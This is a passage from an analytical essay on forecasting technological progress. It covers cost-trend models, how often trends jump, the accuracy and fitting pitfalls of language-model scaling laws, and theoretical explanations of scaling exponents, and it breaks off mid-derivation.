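Each year the logarithm of the price changes by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n with standard deviation σ. Unforeseen discoveries can enter the model as shocks. A shock has a permanent effect, so if an invention makes solar panels 20 per cent cheaper this year, next year's change starts from the lower price. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a straight line through all the data, which treats the same drop as a temporary departure from the line.

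To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest cost and extended the average yearly change of the past m years. Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons:

- New shocks accumulate. They are independent, so their variances add up to σ²τ.
- The estimate of the drift is slightly off, because it is an average of only m noisy changes. Its variance is σ²/m. Over τ years the mistake grows τ times as large, which makes the variance σ²τ²/m.

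The variance of the total error is therefore σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With six past changes to learn from, the variance five years ahead is σ²(5 + 25/6), or about 9.2σ², so the typical error is 3.0σ. Ten years ahead the variance is σ²(10 + 100/6), or about 26.7σ², and the typical error is 5.2σ. Most of the ten-year variance comes from misjudging the drift, which a longer record would help with. No amount of past data reduces the part that comes from future shocks. (Farmer and Lafond also widen the range somewhat because a forecaster has to estimate σ from the same few years.)

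For solar panels they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a σ of 0.15. Over ten years that drift lowers the price to 37 per cent of its starting level. The typical error is 5.2 × 0.15, or about 0.77 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 2.2 in either direction. The method therefore forecasts that a panel will cost between 17 and 80 per cent of today's price, with about a one in three chance of falling outside that range. This forecast is useful, but too imprecise for work such as designing a bridge.

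Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including transistors, beer and many industrial chemicals, with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. The shocks were not independent, since years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another. Farmer and Lafond then added a correlation between successive shocks, and the new model matched the errors well at all 20 forecast lengths. However, they chose the strength of the correlation to produce that match, so part of the agreement is a result of the fitting. The strength they chose was also much higher than the average they got by measuring the correlation directly.

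With this correction and 33 years of data on solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Such a forecast addresses Popper's worry about reversals by giving the probability of one. Some of the 53 technologies changed trend abruptly, and Farmer and Lafond included the resulting errors when they tested the method.

Farmer and Lafond's long-range results deserve less confidence. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, and few technologies have records long enough for a test. Based on the record lengths they list, only nine technologies allow a 20-year forecast, and nearly half of the forecasts at that range are for the price of American milk. They found, however, that giving every technology equal weight left the overall results much the same.

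Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, which may make AI harder to forecast, but the drift usually matters more. Transistor costs had a σ of 0.24, higher than that of solar panels, but their drift of −0.50 meant a nearly 150-fold fall in ten years. A ten-year forecast from six years of data would typically be off by a factor of 3.5, or nearly six if the squared errors are twice as large as the simple model implies. Even with an error that large, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that transistors would become much cheaper.

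None of these forecasts required knowing what engineers would invent, which is good evidence that the pace of improvement can be predictable even when its causes are not. But they all concern the cost of something people were already making. Someone in 1970 with a perfect forecast of transistor costs could not have inferred from it that transistors would one day let people carry a telephone, a camera and a map in one pocket.

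### How often trends jump

A discovery may also bring a larger advance than the trend predicts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020). It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump was 95 years.

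The group examined 38 trends and counted jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

| | All jumps | Over 100 years | Robust | Robust and over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

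Ten events produced the 14 largest robust jumps, because one event can affect several trends. These jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend and 1.4 per cent of new data points.

Nuclear weapons are Popper's best example. Their energy per unit of weight was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives. No one studying that trend in 1935 could have foreseen this, because physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. Yet AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons gave more explosive energy per dollar than earlier explosives. Someone forecasting the cost of explosive energy might have done quite well without having heard of fission, but they would not have foreseen the use of nuclear weapons in the next war.

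Other famous advances brought no jump of more than ten years' progress. The ratings of the best chess programs had none between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, won a leading contest in 2012. AlexNet is a weak test, though, because the group had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

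Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve the forecaster expected. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped 11 times between 1637 and 1876 relative to a linear or exponential curve, but never relative to a hyperbolic curve, which gets steeper even faster than an exponential.

These counts probably overstate how often trends jump. AI Impacts (2019) collected about 90 suggestions of possible jumps, many of them from responses to questions on Facebook and Quora, so it mostly studied trends that someone already thought were unusual. It treats its rates as a loose upper bound. Even so, 12 of 38 is a large enough share that a forecaster can't safely assume a trend will never jump.

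### Technologies that left no trend

Farmer and Lafond selected technologies in a way that made forecasting look easier. They began with 66, chosen mainly because data were available, and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable because they wanted to study technologies that improve, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power would not be one of them. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

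Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis on random halves of the sample and got similar results, which suggests that no single technology drove them. But this check cannot correct a bias that the whole sample shares, since every technology in it had been developed far enough to have a price. Drexler's assemblers have no unit cost because nobody has made one, and nuclear fusion has no record of electricity prices because nobody has sold electricity from it. A study of cost trends leaves out all such failures, however confidently people once predicted success. Language models passed this stage long ago, but forecasters have no trend to extend for an ability that no model has shown to any degree, so they have to argue from something else.

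The random-walk model also allows costs to fall for ever. Real costs have floors, which people can sometimes find by breaking the total into its parts. Fuel makes up about 40 per cent of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. A typical plant turns about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even doubling its efficiency would only halve the fuel bill. The cost of solar panels halves in about seven and a half years. An analyst can tell from these figures that coal power will never become ten times cheaper, even if its total cost has been falling steadily.

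A physical limit shows where a trend must stop, but the trend may stop much earlier. Airliners stopped getting faster when they were still far from any physical limit. Trends can also speed up, which is no easier to foresee. AI Impacts estimates that the record temperature for superconductivity (carrying electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. After researchers found a new class of materials in the 1980s, it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Someone who extended the new rate from the 1993 record of about 133 kelvin would have expected room-temperature superconductors in about 2021, but by then nobody had made one that worked at ordinary pressure.

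## How well do scaling laws predict a model's loss?

Researchers have forecast the loss of some large language models very accurately by training small models before paying to train the large ones. Being able to produce their own data gives them a big advantage over people forecasting solar panel prices, who have to wait for the industry to produce it. But researchers have also published fits that were badly wrong, and their forecasts are much weaker for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

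### Making a scaling law

To make a scaling law, researchers train a series of models with increasing amounts of compute, fit a curve to their losses and extend the curve to predict the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet. Developers call the series a scaling ladder. The ladder in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has eight model sizes, ranging from 365 million to nearly 36 billion parameters used for each token.

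Microsoft AI used its ladder mainly to choose between designs. It fitted a curve to models of its existing design, trained a model with a proposed change, and calculated how much compute the existing design would have needed to reach the same loss. The team repeated this at several sizes because the benefit of a new idea often shrinks as compute grows. One alternative layout looked 3 per cent better by this measure but about 18 per cent worse when the team counted training time instead of arithmetic operations, so the team kept its existing layout. The company relies on these curves for expensive decisions, which is some evidence that they work, although it has little reason to publish the decisions that turned out badly.

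Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In their fits, loss was proportional to about C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 per cent. They also fitted a data law, which related loss to the amount of training text, and they knew that the two laws could not both hold forever. They advised increasing the text only slowly to use compute efficiently, so at some scale the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed for that amount of text. They expected their predictions to break down before that point, but they could not locate it confidently because its position depended heavily on the exact exponents.

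Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind followed with *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers usually call their formula the Chinchilla law, after a model that DeepMind trained to test their advice:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from its limited training text.

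Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer with ten times as much compute who split the increase equally would multiply both the parameters and the tokens by √10, or about 3.16.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
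|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.86 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 4 per cent, because most of the loss is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. The part above the floor falls by 29 per cent. A model with a loss of 1.94 is about as uncertain as someone choosing blindly among 6.9 options, and ten times the compute reduces that to 6.5.

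Researchers estimate the floor, like the exponents, by choosing the value that makes the curve fit best, and nobody has measured it directly. It depends on the kind of text and on how the developer divides that text into tokens.

### Forecasts that came true

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss used a simpler curve of the same kind, L = aC^b + c, where b is negative and c is the floor. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the curve to small models that used from a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute down to about a ten-billionth, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). A developer can try dozens of settings on a small model but cannot afford to do so on a model of GPT-4's size, so it needs a training method that behaves predictably as models grow.

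Marin, an open project that publishes its models and training recipes, made a more recent forecast for a series of models it trained called Delphi, and registered it publicly before knowing the result. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast for the largest was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train, about 300 times as much compute as the forecast required. This is a shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's but better evidence, because anyone can examine the models, the data and the forecast.

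Prediction accuracy depended heavily on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several ways of predicting the loss of Delphi's seven largest runs from 81 smaller ones. Marin's forecast was off by an average of 0.018 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). A plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the same 81 runs was off by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much. The most accurate method used machine learning to correct the Chinchilla formula's errors. Its average error was 0.009 nats, but its error on the largest run was 0.032 nats. I would give more weight to Marin's forecast because it was made in advance, and it is easier to find a good method once the results are known.

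Because the loss falls so slowly as compute grows, a small error in the loss corresponds to a large error in the compute needed to reach it. In the worked example, ten times the compute lowered the loss by only 0.07 nats, so an error of 0.149 nats is large. With the Chinchilla constants and a model of Chinchilla's size, a 0.2 per cent error in the loss corresponds to an error of about 11 per cent in the compute, and a 1 per cent error corresponds to about 70 per cent.

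These successes also depended on training the large model in the same way as the small ones. All the Delphi models shared one recipe, with rules for adjusting the settings as the models grew, and OpenAI likewise kept its methods the same. A scaling law forecasts the loss a particular recipe will reach with more compute. If a developer switches to a better recipe before training the large model, the old curve no longer forecasts that model's loss.

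### How the fitting goes wrong

Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. In Kaplan's fit, the best number of parameters grew with compute, C, as C^0.88, or as C^0.71 after an adjustment for how much text the model processes at each step. With the higher exponent, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 7.6 times larger and give it only 1.3 times as much text. Hoffmann found an exponent of about 0.5, which means making both about 3.2 times larger. Developers who followed Kaplan's advice would have built models much too large for the text they trained on.

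Tomer Porian and colleagues tracked down the causes in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one thing at a time:

- Kaplan's count of compute left out the model's last layer, which accounts for a larger share of the work in a small model. Including it lowered the exponent from 0.88 to 0.70.
- Training began with a long warm-up, a period in which the adjustments to the parameters start small and gradually grow. It was too long for the small models, which had little training left afterwards. Shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60.
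- The small models also needed different training settings from the large ones. Tuning the settings for each size brought the exponent down to 0.52, close to Hoffmann's figure.

None of these mistakes would have been visible in the curve. Kaplan's small models were systematically slightly worse than they should have been, so the curve was smooth but had the wrong slope.

Hoffmann and his colleagues estimated the best model size by three methods, and the formula with the five constants came from the third. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the formula did not fit the data. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication had made the predictions worse. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000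 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

The published constants do not support Chinchilla's own design. According to the formula, the best use of Chinchilla's compute would have been a model with about 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla had only 20. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula, the constants changed and the recommended balance of parameters and tokens agreed with Hoffmann's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) then tested how much various changes to the analysis would alter that recommendation, and found that it held up well.

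The error went uncorrected for two years partly because it made so little difference to the loss. The published formula predicts that the 32-billion-parameter model would have had a loss of 1.93, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla. A developer can misjudge the best size by a factor of two with little effect on the loss. This makes loss easier to forecast, but it also makes it hard to tell from the data which of two quite different formulas is right.

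Scaling-law curves that fit the same data equally well can give very different predictions for larger training runs. The usual fitting software starts from a grid of guesses for the five constants, improves each guess until it stops getting better, and keeps the best result. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published scaling ladders and looked for other sets of constants that fitted the data at least as well as the software's choice. When they extended all the fits to 300 times the largest training run, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the ladder.

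Part of this came from poor searching, since the usual method's fitting error was between 2 and 180 per cent above the lowest possible. But a perfect search would not remove the problem. In an artificial example, two curves that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold in compute. The corresponding differences in loss are much smaller. For a model of Chinchilla's size, a 14-fold difference in compute changes the loss by about 4 per cent, and a 146-fold difference changes it by about 7 per cent. A forecast could therefore be close on loss but far off on the compute needed to reach it. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend that forecasters report the whole range of curves that fit nearly as well as the best one, which seems right, especially when a billion-dollar investment depends on the forecast.

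Most published scaling laws are difficult to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many left out details needed to repeat the work. It also varied the choices that researchers make when fitting, such as the form of the curve and the training setup, and found that they could change the conclusions substantially. It offers a checklist for reporting but no method for getting a good fit, because nobody knows one that always works.

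Even a scaling law that fits well usually describes a model's average loss across many kinds of text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* to see how the gaps in loss between different kinds of text change with scale. They point out that a clean trend in the average can hide large differences between kinds of text. A developer could predict the overall loss correctly and still be surprised by how well the model handles a particular dialect or subject.

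### Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast

Reinforcement learning has no direct equivalent of pretraining loss. Researchers usually measure the share of problems that a model solves, and a share cannot rise above 100 per cent, so a power law cannot continue for ever. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve instead:

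R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after using compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. In one set of experiments, B was about 2 for the preferred recipe. With that value, a model makes 80 per cent of its possible gain by twice M and 94 per cent by four times M.

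The researchers tested the curve on mathematics problems, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). In the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000.

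These forecasts are useful, but they reach only two to three times beyond the data, compared with 300 times for Delphi and 10,000 times for GPT-4. OpenAI and Marin also predicted a large model's loss from separate small models, whereas Khatri and colleagues predicted the rest of a training run from its beginning. Their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on other tests tended to rise along with scores on these problems, but the curve was not a forecast of those other scores.

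The ceiling applies only to one recipe and one model, so it doesn't show how far reinforcement learning can go in general. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent in one comparison. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, although progress was slower at first. The larger model exceeded the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Someone who had fitted a curve to an early recipe could have predicted that recipe's results accurately and still wrongly concluded that reinforcement learning could improve little further.

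Zheng, Lyle and colleagues extended the range in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), but not to language models. They trained programs to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average scores did not follow a predictable curve, because game designers award points in arbitrary amounts, so the researchers switched to Elo ratings, which come from chess. They had the programs play the same set of levels, counted the program with more points on each level as the winner, and calculated ratings from the results.

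The ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the line predicted performance with up to 100 times as much compute. In Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points. On the usual Elo scale, a program with that lead would beat the weaker one on about 78 per cent of levels. Switching to ratings improved the forecast of which program would win, but it didn't predict how many points the program would score in the game.

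In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues also found a range of compute over which the best model size shrank as compute grew, against the overall trend. They linked this to an effect where learning one part of a task interferes with learning another. A model that learns by playing also produces its own training data, so if it plays badly, it may not reach the situations it needs to learn from. For this reason, they argued against expecting a scaling law for every reinforcement learning task.

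Microsoft AI reported steadier results for its language model, whose scores kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training over thousands of steps. This is consistent with the S-shaped curve, because the middle of such a curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale. A straight line is therefore weak evidence about future scores, since a developer in the middle of the curve may be unable to tell how soon the gains will slow.

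### A predictable curve can be an expensive one

The philosopher Toby Ord objects in *The Scaling Paradox*, which Forethought published in January 2025, that reducing loss takes very large increases in compute, even if the scaling laws fit perfectly. Under Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, loss falls as the twentieth root of compute, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Kaplan's graph showed this, with the loss falling from 6 to 3 over a millionfold increase in compute. It looked like rapid progress because both axes were logarithmic and the graph stretched a small range of losses to fill its height.

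GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With Kaplan's exponent, each step would lower the loss by about a fifth. Ord described the laws as showing "poor but predictable scaling". He accepted that people had noticed large improvements at each step, but thought anyone using 70 times the resources was entitled to expect some.

His millionfold figure depends on a formula without a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that nearly all studies find an exponent of about 0.05 when they leave out the floor, while the exponent for the part of the loss above the floor is about 0.154 in the Chinchilla law. With that exponent, halving the part above the floor takes about 90 times the compute, but this is a much smaller improvement than halving the total loss. If the floor really is 1.69, no amount of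 compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94.

The two kinds of formula predict similar losses within the range of the data but diverge beyond it. A thousand times as much compute would lower the loss by 28 per cent under the formula Branwen used for GPT-3, but by only 8 per cent under the Chinchilla formula for a model of Chinchilla's size. Ord's point is also stronger under the Chinchilla formula. In the worked example, ten times the compute lowered the loss by 0.07, and lowering it by the same amount again would take a further 35-fold increase in compute.

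Ord thought scaling could still be a good investment. Developers had started from small budgets, so they could afford to increase them by a factor of thousands, and a model with only slightly lower loss might be worth far more to customers. He also thought someone might find a method that scales much better, since people learn to think from much less text than the whole internet.

Chien-Ping Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that developers can get some of the extra compute from greater efficiency instead of larger budgets. Lu distinguishes the arithmetic that a scaling law requires from the electricity and time it takes to perform it. Better chips, less precise arithmetic, designs that use only part of the model for each token, and better software all reduce the electricity and time without changing the arithmetic the law requires. If efficiency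 doubles β times a year, the same power supply delivers 2^(βt) times as much compute after t years.

Lu takes one value for β from a study of image recognition, in which algorithms became twice as efficient every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. At that rate β is 0.75, and ten years of progress would multiply the compute from a fixed power supply by about 180. With the Chinchilla exponent, this would remove 55 per cent of the loss above the floor. Lu's own formula gives a slightly larger reduction because it adds up the compute from all ten years, but a developer can't normally put ten years of computing into one model.

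Efficiency has sometimes improved much faster. Lu also cites a 280-fold drop in the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 between late 2022 and late 2024, which is about four doublings a year. But this was the price of running a finished model, which a developer can cut by training a smaller model for longer, so the drop is only weak evidence of how fast the cost of reaching a new, lower loss will fall.

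Lu and Ord agree that greater efficiency does not change how steep the curve is, but Lu argues that repeated doublings of efficiency can keep progress affordable, as they did for computer chips under Moore's law. If efficiency doubled every 16 months and the power supply stayed fixed, halving the loss above the floor would take almost nine years. If budgets and algorithms together multiplied effective compute by 12 each year, as in the estimates Ord cites, it would take less than two years.

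Lu says continued scaling requires the doublings, but does not claim that any law guarantees them. They have no agreed pace, and different parts of the technology improve at different rates.

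## Is there a theory that explains the scaling laws?

Researchers have proposed several theories of why loss falls as a power law, but none can predict how fast a large language model's loss will fall. The most successful theory so far predicted, from measurements of the training text, how quickly some small models would improve with more text. For larger models, forecasters still rely on fitted curves.

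### What mathematicians have proved

Some theorems about learning are far more certain than any scaling law. They show that learning can succeed, but they don't give a useful rate.

Universal approximation theorems, which date from around 1989, concern what a neural network can represent. A network with one layer of units between its input and output can match any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired, provided it has enough units. The basic theorems don't show how many units are enough, or that training will find the right parameters. Karl Weierstrass proved a similar result for polynomials in 1885, so universal approximation alone doesn't show that a type of model will become capable of tasks such as writing software.

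In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, described an ideal predictor. It gives every computer program that could have produced the data so far a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count more. If a K-bit program describes the source of the data, the squared errors in the predictor's probabilities, added up over an endless string of bits, have an expected total of at most about 0.35K. For a 1,000-bit program that is about 350, so the errors must eventually approach zero. But the theorem limits only the total and doesn't show when the errors will occur. No computer can run the predictor, because no procedure can work out what every possible program will do.

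Classical generalisation bounds apply to machines that people can build, and they limit how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. In a simple version, a learner chooses among H possible functions using n examples, and the gap between the two error rates is almost certainly below about √(ln H / (2n)). A network that stores each of its P parameters as a 32-bit number can represent at most 2^(32P) functions, so ln H is at most about 22P. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues studied an image-recognition network with about 1.6 million parameters and 50,000 training images. For that network the formula gives a limit of about 19, which is uninformative because the gap between two error rates can't exceed 1.

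Zhang and colleagues also replaced the training labels with random ones. The network still learned every label, but did no better than chance on new images. Trained on the true labels, the same network got well over 80 per cent of new images right. A bound that depends only on the network and the number of images must be the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference, however carefully it is calculated. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such bounds, though loose, help explain why networks often do better with more data. That is fair, since the bounds do shrink as n grows, but it is of almost no use to a forecaster.

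### Dividing the data more finely

A theory useful for forecasting has to produce the exponent, the number in a power law that determines how fast the loss falls. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived one from geometry. They started from the idea that complicated data may vary in relatively few independent ways. A photograph of a face has millions of pixels, but a much smaller number of features, such as pose and lighting, accounts for most of the differences between photographs. The possible combinations of these features form a manifold, whose dimension, d, is the number of independent features.

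The derivation has four steps:

1. Suppose a network divides the manifold into cells with sides of length s and makes a straight-line approximation within each.
2. Covering the manifold takes about s^(−d) cells. If each cell uses a fixed number of parameters, the total number of parameters, N, is proportional to s^(−d).
3. A straight line drawn along a short stretch of a smooth curve misses it by an amount proportional to s². The loss grows as the square of that error, so it is proportional to s⁴.
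4. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d), the loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

In two dimensions, a network with four times as many parameters can halve the length of each cell, which cuts the loss to a sixteenth. The theory implies about 53 dimensions for language, because Kaplan's earlier work found an exponent of 0.076 for model size, and 4/0.076 is about 53. The same improvement in 53 dimensions takes 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion, times as many parameters.

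Sharma and Kaplan first tested the theory on artificial problems whose dimension they could control. They created random "teacher" networks with between two and 19 inputs and trained "student" networks of different sizes to imitate them. They then measured the dimension separately, using the distances between neighbouring points inside the trained students, and found that it closely matched four divided by the exponent. In a harder test, they added together the outputs of a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher. According to the theory, a student can learn the two parts separately, so the exponent should depend on the larger part rather than on all nine inputs, and the experiment confirmed this.

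The theory did worse on language. The measured dimension inside GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was above 90. A dimension of 90 would give an exponent of 0.044, so ten times as many parameters would lower the loss by about 10 per cent, compared with 16 per cent under the measured exponent. Sharma and Kaplan had allowed for this by treating 4/d as a minimum for the exponent, since a network can learn faster when the data have a simpler structure. Their result is consistent with that minimum, but it is weak support because a dimension of 500 would have been consistent too. The measured dimension also varied within the model. It was between 50 and 80 in the first layer and about seven within a single passage of text. The first layer's range includes 53, the dimension that would match the measured exponent, but they sensibly didn't choose that layer just because it fitted. Their method also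 becomes less reliable above about 20 dimensions and usually gives too low a figure, so the true dimension may be further from 53.

The exponent the theory has to match is also uncertain. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that a fit without a floor can easily give an exponent less than half the true one. The figure of 0.076 came from such a fit. The Chinchilla formula, which has a floor, gives an exponent of 0.34 for model size, which would imply a dimension of only about 12. Researchers can't test the theory properly on language until they agree on the exponent.

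Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the geometric argument to training data. They distinguished four cases, according to which resource is growing and whether the other is scarce or plentiful:

| | More training data | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Other resource scarce | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1 (for the network's width) |
| Other resource plentiful | Exponent about 4/d | Exponent about 4/d |

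The exponent of 1 comes from averaging. If a small network already has plenty of data, adding data mostly reduces the effect of which examples happened to be in the training set. The variance of an average over D examples is proportional to 1/D, so the loss approaches its final value at the same rate. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this for several kinds of network and data.

Real networks are usually closer to the cases with an exponent of about 4/d. For these cases, Bahri and colleagues proved under certain assumptions that the loss falls at least as fast as an exponent of 1/d implies, but the factor of four is still a conjecture. The factor held in the experiments with teacher and student networks, but the match on standard image collections was "less clear". Adding noise to the images strongly affected the exponent, while merging the categories the network had to tell apart had no visible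 effect. This suggests that the exponent depends mainly on the inputs rather than on the task.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explained the power law without geometry. They supposed that a model learns separate facts and skills, such as how to continue a numbered list, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then once a model has learned the first n skills, the rest account for loss proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, so the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α).

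"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports an α of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The estimate excludes the largest of the seven models because it didn't fit the trend. With that exponent, a model ten times larger learns ten times as many skills but removes only 17 per cent of the loss above the floor, because the additional skills are rarely useful.

To test whether the mechanism could work, Michaud and colleagues created 500 small tasks and presented some far more often than others. Each task was to decide whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd or an even number. The networks learned each task rather suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss fell smoothly. A smooth scaling law can hide many sudden gains, so the theory interests people who study emergent abilities.

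Their test on language was much less informative, because almost any scaling law would have passed it. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped those whose prediction seemed to depend on the same parameters. If each group represents a skill, a graph of group size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of −1.08. They measured −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they counted this as agreement. But the scaling exponent is the amount by which the slope is steeper than −1. The measured slope therefore implies an exponent of 0.24, nearly three times the actual one, and an uncertainty of 0.2 means it could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Across that range, a tenfold increase in size would lower the loss above the floor by anything from 9 to 64 per cent.

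The theory also predicts that if a model must see a skill some minimum number of times to learn it, the exponent for data should be α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α, the exponent for model size. The Chinchilla formula has a model-size exponent of 0.34, so the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. But the published constants were badly fitted, and Sharma and Kaplan noted that the data exponent was slightly larger than the model-size exponent in almost all the earlier studies they cited, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

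Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in separate units. The loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They could explain this if most tokens depend on many skills, but they admitted that treating learning as gradual might be simpler.

Michaud et al. also assumed that the usefulness of skills follows a power law, without explaining why. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, offered an explanation from percolation theory, the study of how clusters form when neighbouring points on a grid are linked at random. The points are possible inputs, and a link between two neighbours means that the same rule works for both. With few links, the points form many separate clusters. At a critical share of links, the sizes of the clusters follow a power law, and each cluster corresponds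 to one of Michaud's skills. Above that share, one cluster spreads across the whole grid and corresponds to Sharma and Kaplan's manifold.

Deriving both theories from one model is elegant, but the exponents are a problem. At the critical share, on a grid with many dimensions, the predicted exponent for model size is 1, whereas Brill gives about 0.1 as typical of real networks. The two may not be comparable, because Brill measures a model's size in "effective degrees of freedom" and leaves open how these relate to parameters. Above the critical share, the exponent can be smaller, but it then depends on how common the links are, which a forecaster would have to find a way to measure for text. Brill tested the theory on artificial data from percolation simulations, which can show whether the derivation works but not whether language resembles such a grid.

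The loss may follow a power law even when the data does not. Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks to predict random walks, in which a marker moves at random between connected points. Power laws fitted the losses nearly as well as they do for language, and in some cases better, even when the walks had no power law built into them. The shape of the curve is therefore poor evidence for any one of these theories. To tell the theories apart, researchers need predictions of the exponent that experiments could prove wrong.

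### Predicting the exponent from the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) made such a prediction. Its theory concerns how far back in a text a model can usefully look when it predicts the next token. Words far apart are only weakly related, and a model can't learn a weak relationship from a small amount of text because it can't distinguish that relationship from chance.

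They measured two properties of the text. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β). The uncertainty about the next token, for a reader who knows the previous n, falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ). The exponent then follows in three steps:

1. In a training text of P tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of a size proportional to P^(−1/2).
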